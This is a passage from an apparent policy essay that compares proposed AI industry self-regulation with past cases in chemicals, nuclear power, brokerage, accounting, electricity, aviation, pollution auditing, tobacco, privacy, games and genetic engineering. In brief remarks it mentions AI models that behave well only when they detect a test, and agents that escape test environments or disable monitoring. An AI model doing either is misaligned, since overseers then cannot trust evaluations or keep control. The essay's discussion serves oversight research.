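Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Their study is good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

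One difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined in search of help, they might have improved slowly under any programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, partly addressed this by looking at each company's other plants. In an example from an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, local politics might push Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which would make membership cheaper for Dow as a whole. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then be in the programme for reasons unrelated to its own pollution.

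The data covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Plants owned by members released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so membership set plants back by nearly four years. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, found no average effect in most of its tests, so the size of the harm is uncertain. None of these studies found that the programme reduced pollution.

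Responsible Care seems to have done much better on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. In the published version, "Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents" (2013), they estimated that the programme cut accidents at members' plants by about 69 per cent.

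A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its own workers and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies already wanted to prevent explosions, and the codes may have shown them how. If AI companies behave similarly, self-regulation should work best against failures that embarrass the developer or ruin its product, and worst against harm spread thinly across many people outside the company.

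The association later tightened the programme. A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a security programme with outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that by 2005 every member needed independent certification. The pollution studies therefore describe Responsible Care when it was weakest, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes without independent certification.

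### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened every company that owned a reactor, because a second accident anywhere might have shut down the whole industry. By the end of the year, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in "Hostages of Each Other" (1994) and considered it highly successful.

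INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers from other power companies, who watch the operators at work and know what a well-run plant looks like. INPO then rates the plant. It does not publish the ratings but reveals them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly rated company has to face the people whose businesses that company is endangering.

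Financial incentives reinforce the embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums. Companies also protect their own money by inspecting one another's plants, because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the responsible company's insurance covers.

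INPO also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) behind it, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that by 2000 INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that one of those cases ended in a shutdown. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had complained about poor management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked much better once the plant was earning nothing. INPO told the company's directors that its senior managers were to blame, and the top executives soon left.

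American reactors became more reliable. They produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. Every reactor owner joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this problem as one reason for studying the chemical industry instead.

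INPO and the NRC both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressurised cooling water.

Rees thought that limited competition helped, and Thomas contrasts this with AI. In the 1980s most power companies had local monopolies and could pass the cost of safety on to customers. But in "Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety" (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman found no sign that safety got worse when reactors later moved into competitive markets, and some measures of it improved.

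Competition may do more damage in AI than in nuclear power because an AI developer can earn more by releasing a model before testing is finished. A reactor's owner, by contrast, loses revenue whenever a fault forces a shutdown.

### Stockbrokers

FINRA, the brokers' industry body, supervises more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people, by its own count. In "The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct" (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used records that FINRA publishes for a statistical study of their conduct.

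About 7 per cent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, such as selling unsuitable investments or trading without permission. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers caught in misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those found another in the industry within a year. FINRA deserves credit for publishing the records, but it let many repeat offenders go on advising customers. The study doesn't show that a government agency would have done better, because FINRA oversees every broker and there was no group overseen only by a government agency to compare.

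FINRA has also been slow to use a new power to label high-risk firms "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, Fortune (2026) reports. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms involved in securities litigation, so it has some interest in finding fault with brokers. But it worked from public records of complaints and regulatory actions.

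The worst failure occurred under FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that, for 70 of 100 large stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths. A dealer might buy a share at $20 and sell it at $20.25, but hardly ever at $20.125, so customers paid a spread of at least 25 cents a share. Soon after newspapers covered the finding, dealers in several major stocks began to use odd eighths.

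Two academics using public price data had noticed a problem that the association, the industry's own regulator, had missed or tolerated. The SEC, the government agency that supervises such bodies, investigated and concluded in 1996 that the association had not enforced its rules properly and that dealers had too much influence over it. The association then separated its regulatory arm from the market and gave the public more seats on its board.

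The government had needed to strengthen its supervision before, and in 1975 Congress widened the SEC's powers over self-regulatory bodies. William Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, had wanted the government to keep a shotgun behind the door while the industry policed itself. The Cato Institute (2026) writes that the SEC has since moved to "standing in the room", and accepts that some of this change was justified. The history also supports Graham Steele's view that a self-regulatory body for AI should have only a narrow role alongside public oversight.

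FINRA can expel a small brokerage without disturbing the market, because the firm's customers can easily go elsewhere. An AI body with a dozen members would have much more trouble expelling one whose models run in hospitals, banks and the armed forces. Its threats would be more believable if it could also suspend a single model or require extra tests.

### Accounting

Before 2002, American accounting firms inspected each other. Every three years, one large firm reviewed another's procedures under a supervisory board that the profession paid for. None of the largest firms ever failed a review. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean report around December 2001, when Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt after hiding large debts from its investors.

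Peer review among accounting firms had some value. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found in "The Credibility of Self-Regulation" (2005) that firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a bad one. But the largest firms had little to gain from failing one another, since each would later be reviewed itself.

Congress replaced peer review of listed companies' auditors with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation under the SEC. The board decides who may audit these companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. According to *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

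Auditing probably improved. Mark DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors had left the market after the reform and had done worse work than those that stayed. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in America. Auditors open to the board's inspections were more likely than those in countries that blocked its inspectors to warn that a client might go bankrupt and to report weak financial controls.

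Many audits are still poor despite public inspection. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they examined. They tend to choose riskier audits, so the figure overstates how common such deficiencies are. The revolving door has also caused problems. Former board employees helped staff at KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, obtain confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

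Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that AI oversight also needs independent verification. But accountants have detailed rules for what counts as correct accounts. An AI auditor may be fully independent and still have no agreed way to decide whether a model is safe.

### Electricity

American power companies wrote voluntary standards for their shared grid after a blackout in 1965, through what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that their owner, FirstEnergy, had not trimmed. Its alarm software had failed, so its operators didn't realise what was happening. The failures spread and cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. (FirstEnergy also owned the corroded reactor at Davis-Besse.)

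A joint American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and others had violated NERC's standards. Its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. Congress did so in 2005, and the first 83 binding standards took effect in June 2007 under the supervision of the federal energy regulator. NERC kept its technical committees and much of its expertise, but its members could now be fined up to $1 million a day.

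The eastern grid has not had another blackout on that scale. Since such blackouts were rare before 2003 too, this is only modest evidence that binding rules worked.

Preparation for cold weather is a more useful comparison because NERC left it voluntary for longer. After a freeze shut down power plants in Texas in 2011, federal and NERC investigators recommended that owners protect their equipment against cold, but NERC issued guidance instead of a binding standard. In February 2021 many plants froze again, millions of people lost power, and Texas officials counted 246 deaths from the storm. A mandatory standard took effect in 2023. An industry body with legal power can still respond to a serious risk with only voluntary advice, which is a reason to let its supervisor require a binding rule.

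Grid companies have a stronger reason to care about each other's conduct than AI companies do. When one company's line fails, the electricity moves to its neighbours' lines within seconds and may overload them. A badly tested AI model doesn't damage a rival's model in this way.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers do much of the checking of their own designs. Boeing employees examine a design and certify on the FAA's behalf that it meets the rules. The FAA once chose many of these employees, and they reported to its engineers. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing managers selected and supervised them.

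Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without properly informing the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed. The FAA had also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

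As work on the aircraft progressed, the FAA delegated more of the certification plans to Boeing, from 28 of 87 at first to 79 of 91 by late 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The final report of the House transportation committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure from Boeing.

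Not all the inquiries blamed delegation. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was generally sound and had helped make flying very safe. The House committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own engineers at Boeing's request, so more public staff would not necessarily have prevented the crashes. Later in 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and banned companies from interfering with them.

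The White House accord also relies partly on companies' internal safety staff, who would have even less protection than Boeing's checkers because they have no public duty and no regulator to report to. Aviation has another advantage over AI. After a crash, independent investigators can recover the flight recorders and usually establish the cause. The FAA can then ground every aircraft of that type, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

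### The auditors of Gujarat

Companies choose and pay their own auditors in most industries, and they will do so under the White House accord. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996 a court order required highly polluting plants there to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. The rules looked strict because auditors needed science or engineering qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

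In practice, many auditors didn't do the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one could cost 40,000. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on an experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the old system and randomly assigned the rest to a new one.

| | Old system | New system |
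|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| **Who paid** | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $960) in the first year |
| **Who checked the auditor** | Hardly anyone | Independent technicians, who repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning |
| **Reward for accuracy** | None | Higher pay for more accurate auditors in the second year |

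The researchers also sent technicians to plants under the old system to check the accuracy of ordinary audits. They found that 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because a dirty plant that claimed to be very clean would have looked suspicious.

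Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from hiring more honest people.

Some misreporting probably continued under the new system. According to the team's report for its funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, auditors under the old system put 73 per cent of smoke readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while technicians found 19 per cent in that range. Under the new system, auditors put 39 per cent there, while technicians found 14 per cent.

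The plants' emissions also fell, by 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so honest reports put those plants at the greatest risk. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in January 2015.

A second part of the experiment shows that extra inspections achieved little when they rarely led to costly penalties. The regulator more than doubled its own inspections at a random half of a larger group of plants, from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Inspectors issued more than twice as many citations, but the regulator did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity. Pollution at these plants did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

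Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost of better auditing at about $580 per plant per year, including the repeat visits, and the benefit of cleaner air and water at roughly $7,300. They call both figures tentative because they could not measure what the plants spent on reducing pollution.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment would work without the repeat visits, or central payment without random assignment. This matters for AI because legislators might adopt only the easiest of them to enact. Duflo and colleagues also expected the reform to matter less for Gujarat's largest plants, whose auditors were mostly big nonprofit institutions with reputations to protect. AI evaluators such as METR may have similar reasons to be honest, but commercial firms that depend on a few very large clients may not.

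The repeat visits would be the hardest part to copy in AI. A technician can take a second sample from the same chimney a few days later and compare the results. A second AI evaluator can rerun the same test, but if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, both evaluators will reach the same wrong answer. Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators, and few organisations can yet assess a frontier model.

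### How AI's conditions compare

Four conditions help explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care did on pollution: the nuclear industry has few companies, a failure at one can hurt them all, outsiders can measure failures, and a government regulator can step in if self-regulation falls short.

| Industry | Companies | How one company's failure affects the others | What outsiders can measure | Regulator in reserve |
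|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | About 55 in the 1980s | An accident could close them all, and they share the bill | Shutdowns, output, radiation | Can close a plant |
| Chemicals | 130 to 160 in Responsible Care | Damages a shared reputation | Reported emissions, accidents | Enforces pollution law, but not the codes |
| Brokers | More than 3,200 | Little effect | Complaints, prices | Can overrule FINRA |
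| Electricity | More than 1,000 | Can black out neighbours | Power cuts | Can order a standard and impose fines |
| Frontier AI | About a dozen | Damages a shared reputation, but may bring rivals customers | Break-ins that victims notice, some test results | Can sue over deception, with few powers specific to AI |

AI has so few leading companies that each can know what the others are doing. However, a small group can also agree to be lenient with each other, as the large accounting firms seem to have done. The group may not stay small, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability is falling quickly and some of the developers are in China, beyond the reach of an American industry body.

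AI companies are affected by each other's accidents, but less than reactor owners are. The break-ins of 2026 led to an accord that covered six companies, including some whose models had not caused them. However, a business that loses confidence in one developer can switch to another, so an accident at one company may increase its rivals' sales. King and Lenox make a related point about the chemical industry. Fishermen who overfish reduce their own catch, but polluters mainly risk their reputation, which a trade association can protect with public relations instead of cleaner plants.

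Congress could make AI companies share more of the risk by copying the nuclear industry's joint liability. If each of six developers had to pay up to $2 billion towards any catastrophe that one of them caused, each would have a financial reason to care about the other five's safety and a good argument for inspecting them. Such a rule would need an exception to antitrust law, and safeguards to stop companies from using inspections to learn their rivals' secrets.

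A reserve regulator matters most for companies that don't respond to peer pressure. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution* suggests that most companies' voluntary compliance may depend on someone forcing the minority of free riders to comply. American officials have some power over AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, but it used export controls, which are a poor substitute for a regulator with inspectors, safety standards and a range of penalties. An industry body that found a dangerous model would have no equivalent of the NRC to report it to.

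Measurement is probably the hardest condition for AI to meet. Nuclear accidents are too rare to be a useful measure of safety, so INPO tracks more common warning signs, such as emergency shutdowns. AI companies could count how often their agents escape a test environment or disable monitoring, but at present each company decides what to look for and what to publish. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. They could study chemicals because a 1986 law, passed by Congress after Bhopal, required plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care.

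## Self-regulation and the delay of law in other industries

Self-regulation can improve companies' behavior, as it seems to have done at nuclear plants, and still harm the public by preventing a law that would have achieved more. It can also achieve nothing and delay no law, if none was coming.

The threat model predicts that companies will do just enough to make a law unlikely. If a legislature has a 20 per cent chance of passing a law each year, and an industry code cuts that to 5 per cent, the average wait rises from 5 years to 20. But historians see only one outcome. In this example, twelve years without a law would happen about 7 per cent of the time without the code and 54 per cent with it, so a long delay at most suggests that the code caused it. In real cases nobody knows the percentages, so researchers have to rely on records of what companies and legislators were thinking, and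 on comparisons with places where the industry did less.

### Tobacco

In January 1954 American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. Sales were falling after reports linked smoking to lung cancer. The companies accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility" and promised to work closely with public health officials. They also set up a committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay for research.

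*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that by 1986 the council had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this was good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually controlled the funding. They turned down proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and looked for studies that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. The idea of funding research came from John Hill, who ran a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts how he persuaded the companies that they could sow doubt more effectively by funding science than by shunning it.

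Doubt about whether smoking causes lung cancer persisted after the evidence no longer supported it. In 1957 a study group that included members of the National Cancer Institute concluded that smoking had been established "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a cause of lung cancer, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. Congress did not require warning labels until 1965, and the same law barred regulators for several years from requiring warnings in advertisements.

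The industry also influenced which questions officials asked. The National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan its smoking programme because they knew the product and would have to make any replacement. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the programme's main goal was a safer cigarette. That was a reasonable aim when tens of millions of Americans smoked, but a committee that included cigarette makers was unlikely to spend much time on shrinking the cigarette market.

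Later, the industry ran a campaign that claimed to help parents keep their children from smoking. It appeared in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people. According to *Harmful Marketing*, the industry never intended the campaign to reach parents and used it to reassure politicians that they did not need to regulate.

The companies' intent is unusually well documented, because lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release their internal files. The files can't show how much sooner a law would have come if the companies had kept quiet. A law faced other obstacles too, since about half of American men smoked in the 1950s and tobacco-growing states had powerful representatives in Congress. Governments could also accept the science and still do nothing. *Promoting smoking and fighting cancer in Australian migrant newspapers, 1930–60* describes how, in 1960, Australia's health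 minister released findings that linked smoking to cancer, said they came from the highest medical authorities, and called smoking a matter for "private decision".

Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, and the American ban took effect in 1971. This suggests that some American laws could have come several years earlier. But British tobacco companies funded research too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the American campaign.

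### Who pays for AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' funding of universities resembles the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for awards or grants from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many professors published too little about their funding to tell whether they had taken company money. The last column below shows how far the true share of professors with company funding could be from the estimate if none or all of those professors had taken it.

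| Professors | Funding known | Had company funding | Share of those known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 149 of 267 | 77 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 83 of 135 | 48 | 58% | 36–74% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 33 of 49 | 19 | 58% | 39–71% |

When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and student funding, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers whose history they could establish had some financial tie to the companies. This measure is so broad that it would also include Mohamed Abdalla, who was an intern at Google.

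Professors who had written about ethics were no more likely to have company funding than other AI professors. There is therefore no evidence here that companies were singling out ethics researchers, although a company that funds nearly everyone in a field may still influence it. Company money was also present at research conferences. At NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception featured the heads of AI at big banks.

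The study doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) tested this directly for tobacco by examining 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Of the 31 by authors with tobacco industry ties, 29 concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful, compared with 10 of the 75 by other authors. Someone could do the same for AI by comparing what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about, say, police use of facial recognition.

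Individual examples support both sides. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft when "Gender Shades" exposed errors in the company's software. She later left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google also told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone", according to internal documents reported by Reuters.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge several limits. The four universities are among the richest in the field, most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the harm from an algorithm is harder to establish than a death from smoking. Researchers may also need a company's cooperation to study its systems. Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, which they found made readers take conflicts of interest more seriously. They don't claim that technology companies intend to distort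 research, because no lawsuit has exposed the companies' files as the tobacco cases did.

The effect of company research funding on law is even less certain. Such funding did not prevent the AI Act in Europe. The United States passed no comparable law, but the effect of research funding there would be hard to separate from that of lobbying or of Congress's general difficulty in passing laws.

### Online privacy

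In 1998 the FTC surveyed about 1,400 American websites. More than 85 per cent collected personal information, but only 14 per cent of the commercial sites in its main sample said anything about how they used it. The FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children's privacy, and Congress passed one that October. The FTC gave companies more time to protect adults' privacy voluntarily, and in July 1999 it advised Congress that a broader law was not yet needed.

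A year later most of the commissioners had changed their minds. By then 88 per cent of sites posted some kind of privacy statement, but only 20 per cent even partly met all four of the commission's standards. The standards required sites to tell people what data they collected, give them a choice about how it was used, let them see their own data, and keep it secure.

In July 2000 a group of online advertising companies, the Network Advertising Initiative, published a code that let people opt out of advertising based on their browsing. The commission praised the code but still wanted a law, partly to cover companies that had not joined. After the administration changed, the new chairman, Timothy Muris, said in October 2001 that the commission would enforce existing laws instead of seeking new ones. The World Privacy Forum, a research group that campaigns for privacy, later reported that the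 initiative had at one point shrunk to two members. The threat model predicts such a decline when the threat goes away, although the initiative must also have lost members because many internet companies collapsed in those years.

The code had a basic technical flaw. A website recorded a person's choice to opt out in a cookie, a small file on their computer. People who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted the opt-out, and the tracking could start again. For "Why Johnny Can't Opt Out" (2012), Pedro Leon and colleagues tested nine privacy tools, including some that the industry provided, on 45 people. They found that none of the tools let people control tracking effectively.

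By December 2010 the commission's staff had concluded that self-regulation had been "too slow", and in 2012 the commission again asked Congress for a general privacy law. Congress has never passed one. It came closest in July 2022, when a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the House floor.

In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a law on children's privacy, and Congress passed one within months. Congress did nothing where the commission accepted voluntary codes. The comparison is rough, because children are much easier to legislate for. Few politicians want to vote against protecting them.

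The codes also do not explain the delay after 2012 well, because the commission no longer defended them. By then legislators mainly disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. The codes probably did most to delay a law around 1999 and 2000, while the commission was still undecided. Letters and memos from congressional offices in those years might show whether any members dropped their support for a bill because of the codes.

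The codes may have had a longer-lasting effect on the terms of the debate. They dealt with notice and choice, or what companies told people and whether people could refuse. A company could comply and still collect as much data as before if few people opted out. Policymakers in Washington gave much less attention to whether companies should collect the data at all, which a data minimisation rule would address.

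### Video games

In December 1993 senators held hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Senator Joe Lieberman then introduced a bill to create a federal commission on game ratings, which would step in if the industry failed to produce an acceptable system of its own. The industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994, and the bill went no further. Self-regulation clearly forestalled this law, because the bill made federal intervention depend on whether the industry acted first.

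The board rated games by age, with M for players aged 17 and over, but shops decided whether to enforce the ratings. In June 1999, weeks after the Columbine school shooting, President Clinton asked for a study of how companies marketed violent entertainment to children, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Goes Undercover to Study Ratings Enforcement by Entertainment Industry* (2013). The FTC began sending 13- to 16-year-olds into shops without a parent to see whether they could buy M-rated games.

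| Year of survey | Children who could buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005 | 42% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

The FTC found that in 2005 national chains sold the games to 35 per cent of the children, while regional and local shops sold them to 63 per cent. It also reported a statistically significant fall in the share of children who bought them, from 20 per cent in 2009 to 13 per cent in 2010. By 2012 game shops were stricter than the sellers of other entertainment. The FTC reported that 24 per cent of the children got into R-rated films, 30 per cent bought R-rated DVDs and 47 per cent bought music with a warning label. One chain, Target, refused to sell a game to any of the 37 children who tried.

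This is one of the best results for self-regulation in any industry, but it took a long time. Six years after the board began work, most children could still buy the games it considered unsuitable for them. The Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey* says the industry was "unpleasantly surprised" by the first results. Most large retailers later joined a council that sent its own undercover shoppers to check on members twice a year, as the FTC (2009) told Congress.

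In 2006 many state and federal lawmakers were also still pushing to ban sales of violent games to minors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Survey*. Public measurement and the threat of law coincided, so the figures can't show which of them changed the shops' behaviour.

In this case there is good evidence about what would have happened to a law, because several states passed sales bans and courts blocked them. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban as a violation of free speech. Citing the FTC's findings, the majority reasoned that the voluntary system already did much to keep violent games from children, and that the remaining problem was too small to justify the ban. The voluntary system's success therefore helped to defeat legislation in court as well as in Congress. Even without that system, a ban might well have failed, because the Court also held that the state had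 not shown that violent games harm children. It is less certain how the Court would have ruled on Lieberman's 1994 bill, which was mainly about ratings.

The board was slower to act on a practice that made its members money. Many games sell "loot boxes", which contain random items that players can't see before paying. In 2017 the board said these were not gambling. In 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator declared some of them illegal, and in 2020 the board began to label games that sold random items.

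### Genetic engineering

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Berg postponed the work after another scientist phoned him to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments of this kind until they understood the dangers better. By Berg's account, every laboratory complied.

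In February 1975, about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. Berg chose whom to invite. A few lawyers spoke. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

The organisers kept several questions off the agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by calling the technique "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", then said the meeting would not cover that subject. One working group drafted a call for a treaty against engineered microbes for military use. The organisers left the call out of the final statement because participants disagreed over whether it infringed their freedom of inquiry, as Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*.

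Genetic change in humans was off the agenda too. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) reports that scientists, philosophers and theologians had argued about cloning and "improving" people since the early 1960s. Shortly before the meeting, a man from Wisconsin wrote to Berg asking whether laboratories would soon be producing human beings. Berg replied, "Sorry, but these matters are not the subject of the conference." The meeting also did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms, such as crops.

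That left the risk of an accident in the laboratory. The participants agreed to match each experiment to a level of containment, which included both physical barriers, such as equipment and sealed rooms that kept microbes in, and biological ones, namely weakened microbes that would die outside the laboratory. A government committee adopted the agreement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended.

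The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued full guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), they at first bound only scientists with NIH grants, but other federal agencies soon applied them to the researchers they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Scientists had designed the rules, and the government enforced them through its research funding. The government began loosening the rules in 1978, as the research came to seem less dangerous. By 1981 they exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of studies used.

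*Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) defends the narrow agenda. The participants had three days to decide whether experiments that laboratories were already planning could make people ill. Gene therapy and engineered crops were still far off, and scientists expected to deal with them when they became "imminent and estimable". Berg also believes that the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm themselves, even though doing so hindered their own work.

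In *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that Asilomar set a bad precedent because scientists reduced the debate to the risks they understood best, so everyone else had to defer to them. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private". On this view, the later fights over genetically modified crops were about the questions Asilomar had left out.

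Some participants partly agreed. One of the four non-scientists at the meeting brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar 25 years later. They agreed that the original meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had "deliberately narrowed the questions under discussion to ones of safety", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). That supports both sides, since a meeting that also tried to settle the ethics of cloning might have agreed on nothing.

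Berg's defence is convincing for human gene therapy, since doctors did not begin the first approved trial until 1990. It doesn't work for weapons, because Baltimore considered them a serious danger at the time. A better defence is that a treaty signed in 1972 already banned biological weapons. The NIH committee gave this reason in 1982 when it decided against adding a weapons ban to its guidelines. But the Soviet Union had secretly begun to develop weapons with the new technique before Asilomar. A statement from the meeting would probably not have stopped a programme that the treaty didn't stop, though it might have made governments focus more on checking compliance.

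The narrowing was also temporary. In 1977 protesters took over the stage at a scientific forum in Washington, chanting "We shall not be cloned". After religious leaders wrote to President Carter in 1980, a presidential commission studied human genetic engineering and published its report, *Splicing Life*, in 1982. The commission's executive director, Alexander Capron, was one of the lawyers who had spoken at Asilomar.

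Asilomar is the closest precedent for agenda narrowing in AI, but it only partly supports the critics of privacy and fairness rules. The experts there favoured a problem they could turn into technical standards, the risk of a catastrophic accident, and left out harder questions about power and purpose. The case therefore equally supports people who worry that AI safety will push out social questions. The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 included both kinds of concern in their principles, although they had no rules to write.

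The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that Congress would pass some law regulating the research, and Time's *Doomsday* called the legislation "impending". Some of the bills would have licensed laboratories, and one approach was to halt the research completely pending a risk assessment. Two major bills got through their committees, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Berg counts avoiding "restrictive national legislation" among the benefits of the scientists' approach, and Jasanoff and colleagues think this was part of its purpose.

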